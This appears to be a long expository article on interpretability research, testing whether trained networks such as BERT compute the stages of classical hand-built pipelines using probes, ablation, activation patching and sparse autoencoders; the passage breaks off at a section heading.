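# Hand-built system designs as hypotheses about what trained neural networks compute

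## What is a hand-built pipeline, and how can it be a hypothesis about a trained network?

A hand-built pipeline is a computer system whose designers chose its stages, the quantity each stage passes on, and the order in which the stages run. Before deep learning, engineers built speech recognisers, vision systems, translation programs and planners this way. A deep neural network does the same jobs, but its makers don't choose its stages. They pick a general architecture and a large set of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are correct. What the network computes between input and output is therefore an empirical question. One hypothesis is that it computes roughly what engineers used to program by hand.

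A design hypothesis is the conjecture that a trained network computes some or all of the stages of a hand-built system. The best-known case concerns BERT, a language model in which researchers looked for the stages of classical text analysis. People specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. An old design is appealing because it gives researchers a list of things to look for, where they would otherwise start from nothing. But researchers who hope to find those things may see them even when they are not there.

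### From three stages to one network

The traditional solution for reading house numbers in street photographs had three stages. Localisation finds where the number is in the picture, segmentation cuts that region into single digits, and recognition decides which digit each piece shows. An engineer can name and check what each stage produces: a box, a set of boundaries, and a list of digits. If the system reads 175 as 17, the engineer can inspect the boundaries to see whether segmentation lost the 5.

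*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues at Google, 2013) replaced the three stages with one network. The network takes in the pixels of a cropped photograph and passes them through eleven hidden layers. Six small classifiers at the end give the answer, one for the number of digits and one for the digit at each of five positions. The network was trained end-to-end, which means that every layer was adjusted using only the error in the final answer, so it was never explicitly trained to find boundaries. It transcribed 96% of the numbers in a public test set with every digit correct. The replacement was only partial, because a separate detector still had to find each number in the wide street panorama.

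Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that the network still carried out the stages of the old pipeline. They suggested that the earlier layers could solve localisation and segmentation, leaving recognition to the later ones. Their evidence was that deeper networks read numbers more accurately, and that shallow networks did not catch up when given more parameters. This fits the guess, but it would fit any other computation that needs many steps equally well. They measured accuracy but did not examine what the layers computed, so the guess remained an untested design hypothesis.

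### Layers, activations and the tools for examining them

The simplest kind of layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a learned offset b, and sets every negative result to zero, so its output is max(0, Wh + b). The numbers a network computes at each layer for a given input, such as a photograph or a sentence, are called its activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers can record every weight and activation, and that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

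Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, the transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. Each layer reads from this list and adds to it rather than overwriting it, which is why *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the stream to a computer's addressable memory. Attention heads move information between positions, using weights that set how much each position draws on the others. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, a head working at the last word might draw mostly on "keys" and carry forward the fact that the subject is plural. Feed-forward layers, which are similar to the simple layer above, then work on each position separately.

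Researchers examine these parts with a few tools. One is the probe, a small model that they train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To probe the house-number network, a researcher would label photographs with the position of the first digit, fit a simple model from one layer's activations to those labels, and test it on new photographs. If the probe succeeds, the layer's activations contain information about the digit's position, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though nothing in the pond uses that information.

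In ablation, the researcher goes further and intervenes, removing or zeroing part of the network to see how the output changes. The results can be hard to interpret because a single unit often takes part in several computations, so removing it can disrupt all of them.

Activation patching is more exact. The researcher replaces activations from one input with those from another and observes the effect on the output. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, a model first completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. The model then runs on "The capital of Germany is", with one component's activations replaced by the stored ones. If it now answers "Paris", that component carries something that affects the answer. The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson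 and colleagues, 2025) points out that it cannot show where the model represents what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

A sparse feature is a direction in activation space that an algorithm finds without labels and that is active on few inputs. A person or another model then describes it, for example as "names of capital cities". The usual algorithm, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a very long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, but the reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put a reconstruction from a 16-million-entry list back into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of its computing power. An attribution graph is a diagram showing, for one prompt, which sparse features influence which others and the output, so it also omits whatever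 the features leave out.

The tools arrived in roughly this order, which matters when weighing older results. Barez and colleagues date the wave of probing studies to 2016–2019, and sparse autoencoders at the scale of billions of parameters to 2024. Much of the early evidence for design hypotheses therefore comes from probes.

### Four claims

"The network does what the old system did" can mean four things, and each takes more evidence than the one before.

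| Claim | Meaning for the house-number network | Tools that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A researcher can read the number's location, the digit boundaries and the digits from the activations | Probes; sparse features |
| Order | Location becomes readable in earlier layers than boundaries, and boundaries earlier than digits | Probes at every layer |
| Use | The network relies on location and boundaries to produce its answer | Ablation; activation patching |
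| Procedure | The network computes boundaries from location, and digits from boundaries, by the engineers' steps | Patching of single connections; attribution graphs; hand-written replacement parts |

A network may not use the information that becomes readable in an earlier layer to compute what becomes readable in a later one. For example, location might become readable in layer three and boundaries in layer five, even though the network computes each separately from the pixels and uses neither to identify the digits.

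To show that a network uses information it encodes, an experimenter needs an intervention whose result the design predicts in detail. Suppose a photograph shows 175 on a door and 42 on a gatepost. If the network reads whatever lies at the location it has encoded, then patching in the gatepost's location should change the answer from 175 to 42. A drop in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, because almost any damage lowers accuracy. Millière and Buckner likewise argue that the change in behaviour should match the hypothesis and should not be explainable just by the altered activations being unusual.

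They also list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for saying that an activation pattern represents something: it must carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. The last condition suggests testing the network on photographs it misreads. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a photograph in which the edge of a door could be mistaken for a fourth digit. If the network works with boundaries, then when it makes this kind of mistake, a probe should find a boundary around the door's edge, and removing that boundary should correct the answer.

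A claim about procedure is the hardest to establish, because different methods can compute the same quantity. One program might find digit boundaries by looking for blank columns between strokes, while another might try every digit shape at every position and keep the best fits. A probe for boundaries would succeed on both, and a patching experiment might too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes a related distinction between semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies what it does with those representations. To identify the procedure, researchers have to trace the individual steps, for instance by patching only the connection between two components. They can also write a replacement for part of the network by hand, based on their account of it, and test whether the whole network still works.

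### Two directions of research

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to studying a network's mechanisms. In the first, researchers start with a concept, such as digit boundaries, and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it, for example with a probe. In the second, reverse engineering, they first take the network apart, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then work out what each part does.

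Testing a design hypothesis nearly always means searching the network for components with given roles, since the hand-built system supplies the roles. DeepBase (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) is a software system that was an early attempt to make this search explicit. Its user writes "hypothesis functions", small programs that take the same input as the network and output one number per symbol. The paper's running example is a network of 500 units that completes database queries character by character. To test whether the network has learned to detect the keyword SELECT, the user writes a function that outputs 1 for each character of that word and 0 for every other character. For the query "SELECT 1 FROM a", it outputs six ones and then nine zeros. DeepBase runs the network on the same queries and computes how closely each unit, or a group of units together, follows that pattern.

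A hypothesis function can also come from inside a hand-built program, which is the most literal form of design hypothesis. Sellam and colleagues give the example of a shift-reduce parser, a classical program that reads a text symbol by symbol and keeps unfinished phrases on a stack. The height of the stack after each symbol is a number, so one can check whether the activation of any unit in the network follows it.

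With hundreds of hypotheses and thousands of units, some will match by chance. Sellam and colleagues warn of these false positives and guard against them by altering the input. In "He watched Rick and Morty", for example, units that detect conjunctions should react little when "or" replaces "and", but much more when "chicken" does. This filters out chance matches, but it examines only activations, not the network's output. It therefore gives stronger evidence that a feature is present in the network without showing whether the network uses it.

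Researchers' expectations can still affect reverse engineering, though it seems less likely to turn up only what they expected and can reveal things that no engineer had thought of. The expectations enter when someone looks at the inputs that activate a feature and describes what they share. Sharkey and colleagues caution that people may project human concepts onto a model that works with unfamiliar ones. They add that the field has too often treated such descriptions as conclusions when they were hypotheses.

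### Why expect a match, and why not

The case for treating a hand-built pipeline as a hypothesis about a trained network goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) distinguished four levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: the computation it performs, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms the algorithm runs on, and the hardware. Marr and Poggio (1976) had set out the same scheme a few months earlier in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. Marr's 1982 book reduced these to the three levels used today: computation, algorithm and implementation. Marr held that the problem determines the computation. If that is right, engineers who analysed a problem correctly learned something about every system that solves it, including trained networks.

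Marr's own account limits this argument, because he held that the algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as on the problem. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. With fast digital memory, one would use the fast Fourier transform, which works in serial steps; with a laser and photographic plates, one would use an optical method that works in parallel. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which applies Marr's levels to language models, gives the example of birds, which all obey the same aerodynamics although some flap and others soar. Marr's argument therefore gives some reason to expect presence, at least for quantities that every solution needs, but much less reason to expect the engineers' procedure in a network that runs on different mechanisms. *Whither symbols in the era of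 advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly argues that a system of symbols and rules may correctly describe the problem that people solve, while something closer to a neural network solves it, very nearly but not perfectly.

It can also be hard to know what problem a network is solving. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) uses language to show why this matters. If the purpose of language is to structure thought, syntax trees are a natural guess about the algorithm, but if its purpose is communication, they may be a poor one. A trained network's problem is whatever its training objective rewards, which may not be the problem the engineers had in mind. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a gap that no hand-built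 counter would show. This is presumably because GPT-4 had learned to predict text, and 30 appears more often in text than 29.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) have since given a mathematical argument for convergence. They start from the intuition that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. They compare two networks that solve the same task and whose activations, in two successive layers, already match up to a linear rescaling and mixing (plus a constant shift). They prove that if the earlier of these layers has d units, and any such network needs at least m units there to solve the task, then at least a fraction m/d of the units match one for one. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, then at least 80 of the 100 have a counterpart in the other network. They also prove that for minimal networks, which contain no redundant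 units, a match at the final layer almost always implies a match in the layers before it.

The theorems depend on assumptions that Yamins and Nayebi leave for future work to check. The main ones are that real networks are close to minimal and that training does not lead them to the rare exceptions. The theorems also compare networks only with one another and, by extension, with brains, not with an engineer's design, so two networks could match unit for unit while using a method that nobody has ever programmed.

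The classic statement of the opposite expectation is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton finds the same pattern repeated over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a system, which helps for a while, but progress levels off and a general method using far more computing power overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outdid systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied on such knowledge even less. In vision, researchers replaced edges and other hand-designed features with networks that assume little more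 than convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image.

This is strong evidence about how to build systems but weaker evidence about what trained systems contain, since a network may learn a stage that is a bad thing to program. Speech researchers, for example, may have described phonemes too rigidly for their programs to work well, and a network may still learn a better version of them. Sutton also claims that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If he is right, any match between a network and a tidy diagram of stages will be partial at best. Most researchers who study network mechanisms are betting that he is wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this bet "Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that humans can understand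 the algorithms by which networks generalise. That conjecture is still weaker than a design hypothesis, because people might come to understand an algorithm that no engineer had written down.

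## Does BERT contain the stages of classical text analysis?

Classical text analysis divided the interpretation of a sentence into stages, each of which supplied labels to the next. In "Maria told the mayor of Lyon that she would resign", a part-of-speech tagger marks "told" as a verb and "mayor" as a noun. A parser identifies the grammatical structure, such as that "of Lyon" belongs with "the mayor" and not with "told". Named-entity recognition labels Maria as a person and Lyon as a place. Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom, so Maria is the teller and the mayor is the listener. Coreference resolution then determines whether "she" means Maria or the mayor. The parser uses the part-of-speech tags to find the verbs, and the role labeller uses the parse to find each verb's subject. In the simplest versions, labels only pass forwards, so a wrong tag at the start can cause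 errors in every later stage.

BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, learned without any of these labels. Its training procedure hides some words in a passage, and BERT predicts these "masked" words from the text on both sides. Grammar helps with this, since a gap between "the dogs" and "barking" calls for a plural verb, but the training doesn't directly reward tagging or parsing. The model comes in two sizes, BERT-base with 12 layers and BERT-large with 24.

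### Locating the stages by layer

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether BERT learns linguistic abstractions or only summarises which words occur together. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained an edge probe, which predicts a label from the activations for one or two stretches of words. For part-of-speech tagging, the probe receives the activations for a single word, and for coreference it receives those for two phrases and predicts whether they refer to the same thing. The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information about the context has to come from BERT.

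They used two measures to find which layers matter for each task. For the first, the probe reads a mixture of the activations at all layers:

h = γ · Σ s(ℓ) · h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, the mixing weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to 1, and γ sets the overall scale. Training adjusts the weights separately for each task. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

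centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

A centre of gravity of 11 could mean that the probe relies on layer 11, or that it draws equally on layers 0 to 22. So Tenney and colleagues also measured how far each set of weights was from an even spread.

The second measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first probe sees only layer 0, which holds the word embeddings before BERT has mixed in any context. The next sees layers 0 and 1, the one after that layers 0 to 2, and so on. The gain from adding layer ℓ is

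Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ−1)

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Suppose a part-of-speech probe on an imaginary four-layer network scores 60 with layer 0 alone, then 80, 88, 90 and 90 as layers 1 to 4 become available. The gains are 20, 8, 2 and 0, so the expected layer is (1×20 + 2×8 + 3×2 + 4×0) / 30 = 1.4. If a coreference probe scores 50, 52, 58, 70 and 80, its gains are 2, 6, 12 and 10, and its expected layer is 90 / 30 = 3.0. Tagging comes before coreference in this network only in the sense that its score improves earlier. The expected layer also ignores the 60 points the tagging probe scored at layer 0, from the words alone.

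On average, the tasks appeared in BERT in the order of the classical pipeline: part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. However, the two measures gave different locations for this processing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, the gains for BERT-large are mostly highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. The paper's explanation is that many examples can be guessed early from shallow statistics, and only the hard ones need the later layers. If so, an expected layer depends partly on how many easy examples the test set contains, and does not mark where BERT performs a task.

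*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied mixing weights to a Dutch model, BERTje, and to the multilingual version of BERT, and found an order in both similar to the English one. The weights had several peaks and valleys for each task, so no single layer held all the information needed for a task. The English order itself is less settled in the middle than at the ends. The paper summarises it with named entities before dependency parsing, while Tenney and colleagues' own summary puts parsing first.

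### Sentences that depart from the average

An order averaged over thousands of examples may not hold for a given sentence. Tenney and colleagues checked individual sentences by following the probes' predictions through the layers, and two of their cases show how much the order can vary.

In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", by layers 2–3 the semantic-role probe settles on "toronto" as the thing acted upon. The entity probe first labels it as a place and only switches to an organisation, the sports team, over layers 3–7. Here the role is clear before the entity type, the reverse of the classical order.

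The other begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". At first the probes label "today" as an ordinary noun and a date. Because "China Today" is a name, the part-of-speech label changes to proper noun over layers 3–5, and the entity label changes to organisation over layers 4–5. Over layers 6–9 the role probe begins to label "china today" as the agent of "blacked out". The changes come in roughly the classical order, but later layers corrected a label that was wrong at first. A strictly forward pipeline can't make that correction, because the tagger has finished before the other stages begin.

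Tenney and colleagues concluded that higher-level information can revise low-level decisions. The probes show that decisions were revised, but not why. In the Toronto sentence, information about the role might have helped change the entity label, or BERT might have computed the role and the new label separately from words such as "playoffs" and "hits".

### Whether BERT uses what the probes find

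The 2019 results concerned which properties are present in BERT's activations and in what order they appear. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses such properties, by erasing one from the activations and checking whether BERT became worse at predicting words.

To erase parts of speech, for example, they train a linear probe to predict them and find the directions in activation space that the probe relies on. They then remove those directions. For a single direction w, this means replacing the activation h with

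h − (h·w / |w|²) · w

which leaves nothing of h along w. They train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and continue until a linear probe does scarcely better than always guessing the commonest label.

They added two controls to rule out general damage. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives back the true labels and retrains the prediction step, to check that losing that particular property explains the damage. The results below are for predicting masked words, the task BERT learned in training, with the erasure at the last layer. All figures are percentages.

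| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Word prediction, nothing removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84 | 32 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78 | 13 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Dependency label | 71 | 11 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
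| Named-entity type | 91 | 86 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of phrase | 86 | 59 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of phrase | 83 | 59 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The clearest positive result is for the 12 broad parts of speech. Erasing them lowered BERT's accuracy by over 20 points more than removing random directions did, and accuracy recovered when Elazar and colleagues gave the labels back. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%, and BERT began to predict "rotate" where the text had "and", or "say" where it had "of". We would expect these errors if BERT used part-of-speech information to narrow down its choices, because knowing that a word is a conjunction leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

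Erasing phrase boundaries, by contrast, hardly affected BERT's predictions, even though a probe could read them well. When the words were visible instead of masked, erasing phrase boundaries slightly raised accuracy. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property hurt BERT's predictions, though six is a small sample.

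Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT uses dependency labels, which describe the grammatical link between a word and the word it depends on. Their results on masked words don't support that, because the method had to remove so many directions that nothing useful remained, and removing as many random ones did exactly the same damage. Their results on visible words are stronger evidence, but the gap is still narrow. Accuracy fell from 94% to 7% with the labels erased and to 12% with random directions removed.

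They then erased properties at each layer in turn and measured the effect on the final prediction. When the words were visible, as in Tenney and colleagues' probes, part-of-speech information mattered most at layer 11 of 12, where erasing it lowered performance by 41 points. The pipeline account places this information near the bottom. When the words were masked, part-of-speech information mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, entity type at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. Tagging therefore comes early, as the design predicts, but entities come before phrases, contrary to the design's order.

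The comparison with the 2019 order is inexact because Elazar and colleagues studied BERT-base and removed only information that a linear probe can read. Later layers can also recover information erased from an earlier one. When the researchers erased the broad parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. An early erasure may therefore have a small effect because BERT recovered the information, not because it didn't use it.

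### Whether the order depends on the test data

Coreference often links words that are far apart, while a part-of-speech tag belongs to one word. Perhaps BERT's early layers handle nearby words and its later layers handle distant ones, whatever the linguistic task. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested this on BERT-base with seven tasks. They reproduced the 2019 results but challenged Tenney and colleagues' interpretation.

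For each test example, they measured the context length, the greatest distance between any two words that the label concerns. The expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependency parsing and relation classification as they included examples with longer contexts. When they compared tasks at matched context lengths, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range. The order reversed when the parsing examples all had long contexts and the entity examples all had short ones.

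Suppose parsing has an expected layer of 2 for short examples and 5 for long ones, while named entities have 3 and 6. Parsing is earlier at both lengths. But a test set with only long parsing examples and only short entity examples would give averages of 5 for parsing and 3 for entities, so a researcher who looked only at those averages would report the opposite order.

Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so varying the lengths can't produce every order, and some regularity comes from BERT itself. But a published ranking also depends partly on the sentences in the test set. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend reporting expected layers separately for each range of lengths, or using the same distribution of lengths for both tasks being compared. In one comparison, using the same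 distribution shrank the gap between two tasks by 86%.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined the question more broadly. Its probe, GridLoc, locates information by token position as well as by layer, and the paper also considered the probe's training rounds and random seeds. Rounds and seeds matter because the mixing weights are learned in training. If the centre of gravity for parsing were 13.0 with one seed and 13.8 with another, we could learn nothing about BERT from a gap of 0.5 between parsing and named entities. Niu and colleagues judged that the evidence did not support a clean separation of linguistic levels by layer. They found structure in BERT that matches linguistic distinctions, but the regularities GridLoc found were stronger than those by depth, and they doubted that depth was the right way to explain the model at all.

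### Tests on newer language models

BERT is small by current standards, and it uses context from both sides of a token, while most current language models predict each token only from the ones before it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine whether anything like the classical order of stages appears in these newer models.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Accuracy for the dictionary form was highest in the first layers and then fell, in one model from about 90% to 30%. Accuracy for inflection stayed at 90% or above in nearly every layer. This pattern is very consistent across models, but it does not match a pipeline, because inflection, which a classical system extracts at the start along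 with other basic grammatical information, is not concentrated in any particular layers. Another version of the study, from October 2025, covered eight tasks and reported that the classical order persists. The version in the 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics keeps only the two word-level properties.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and is the largest model in this group of studies. The researchers trained no probes. They collected pairs of sentences that paraphrase each other, and pairs with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". At each layer they measured how similar the paired sentences' activations were, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and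 1 means that each sentence's nearest neighbours match. Pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers kept the words in order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high from the central layers until almost the end.

Acevedo and colleagues say this partly confirms that syntax comes first and meaning later. Meaning emerges with depth, but syntax is present throughout. The early layers may also score paraphrases low only because the wording differs. Matching parts of speech is not quite the same as matching structure, as they acknowledge, so the experiment bears more directly on the tagger's output than on the parser's.

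They also removed each kind of information, using the same subtraction as in amnesic probing. For syntax they subtracted the direction shared by sentences with the same grammar, and for meaning the direction shared by a sentence's translations into six languages. Removing meaning left the syntactic similarity mostly intact, while removing syntax had a stronger effect on the measures of meaning. A pipeline would produce this asymmetry if meaning depended on syntax. But they measured similarity between activations, not the model's predictions, so the result isn't evidence that the model uses this information.

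*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) takes a similar approach using geometry. It identifies tokens that attract or repel others in activation space, and finds that the repelling tokens in early layers are very often function words such as "the" and "of". This becomes less common with depth in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The paper maps this pattern onto the classical pipeline and argues that it avoids the criticisms of earlier attempts because it uses no probes. Avoiding probes removes one source of error, but the contrast between function words and content words is a crude proxy for syntax versus semantics, and the paper finds only "hints" of semantics emerging late.

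*Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) adds syntactic information to a Transformer-XL, an older next-token model, starting at various layers. On a test of grammatical generalisation, the model scored 80.6 when every layer received the information and 73.5 when every layer except the first did. Early syntactic information evidently helps this network, which gives some reason why training might produce it, but the experiment doesn't show what a network learns without being given this information.

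### Which of the four claims survive

The claim that BERT contains the classical stages holds up, since probes can read every stage from its activations. The strength of this evidence depends on how much a probe learns to do the task itself, which researchers test with control tasks and untrained networks.

The classical order holds only loosely. Information about individual words can generally be read from earlier layers than relations between distant words, and in newer models meaning becomes prominent after syntax is already present. The full five-step sequence is unreliable, because it changes with the test examples and some individual sentences don't follow it.

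There is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, moderate evidence that it uses entity types, and little evidence that it uses phrase boundaries at the last layer. The evidence on dependency labels is too weak to decide. None of these experiments tests the classical design's further claim that each stage uses the output of the one before. An experimenter could test it by changing only the part-of-speech information in an early layer and checking whether the parse that a probe recovers from a later layer changes as a classical parser's output would.

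There is no evidence that BERT follows the procedure of classical text analysis. Nobody in this line of work has traced the steps by which BERT gets from words to grammatical structure. In some sentences, later layers correct an early label, which is evidence against a strictly forward pipeline.

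## How can a network seem to match a design it does not use?

A researcher can use an accepted test to find a stage of an old design in a network and still be wrong that the network uses it. Probes, feature descriptions and interventions go wrong in different ways. Researchers learned much of what they know about these errors by running the tests where they should give a negative result, for example on networks with random weights.

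### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a network's activations for "dog" only identify the word. A large enough probe with enough labelled examples can memorise that "dog" is a noun, along with the parts of speech of thousands of other words. The probe will then tag parts of speech accurately, even if the network has never separated nouns from verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much of this a probe can do. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always have tag 17 and "ran" tag 3. A network has no reason to learn these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then calculate

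selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, using 45 parts of speech. The figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

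The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the probe to ten units barely reduced that accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

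The problem was worse for grammar. The real task was to find the word that each word depends on. The control task randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task.

Memorisation can also distort claims about order. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which would suggest that tagging happens in the first layer. But the probe was more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this. The same effect may have contributed to the layer order that researchers reported for BERT.

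Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it the least selective probe in the paper by that measure, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a random task can come only from the probe. If the activations identify each word, they already contain most of what the random task requires. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe's score, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks the property.

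A good control tests for the shortcut that a particular probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

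### Networks that have learned nothing

Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang took ELMo's representations of single words, which contain no context, and passed them through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the result tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer. Random layers scramble their input but don't destroy it, so the probe could still identify each word. Selectivity did differ, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Training also clearly helped with grammatical links, which a simple probe found with 80% accuracy in the untrained network and 90% in ELMo's first layer.

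A probe's raw score can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network learned anything. The evidence of learning is the difference between the probe's scores on the trained network and on an untrained one.

Sparse features are open to the same objection. After a language model has described a feature, researchers often score the description automatically by giving a model the description and passages with certain words marked, then having it judge whether the marks are in the right places. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored descriptions this way for Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies of the same models with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model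 and were further apart in the smallest.

Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of its word embeddings, so that the same word looked different each time it occurred. This suggests that consistent input is enough to produce features that are easy to describe. They suspect that the source is language itself. Any given word or concept is rare, and random layers may preserve or even increase this sparsity.

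Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, a feature was typically active on one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature for prepositions in general would therefore be better evidence of learning than a feature for the word "of", which could easily appear in a random network. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still find real structure in trained models, and that they object to using average scores as proof of it.

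Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder rather than the network. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed these activations fairly well, each accounting for about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

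The researchers then used real activations from the Gemma and Llama models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90. When the researchers used features to make targeted edits, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. The mildest restriction still let each feature's direction turn by up to 37 degrees during training, so that version was far from fully random. But a test that barely separates learned features from largely random ones can't be used to establish that the network uses a feature.

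### Descriptions that fit only some text

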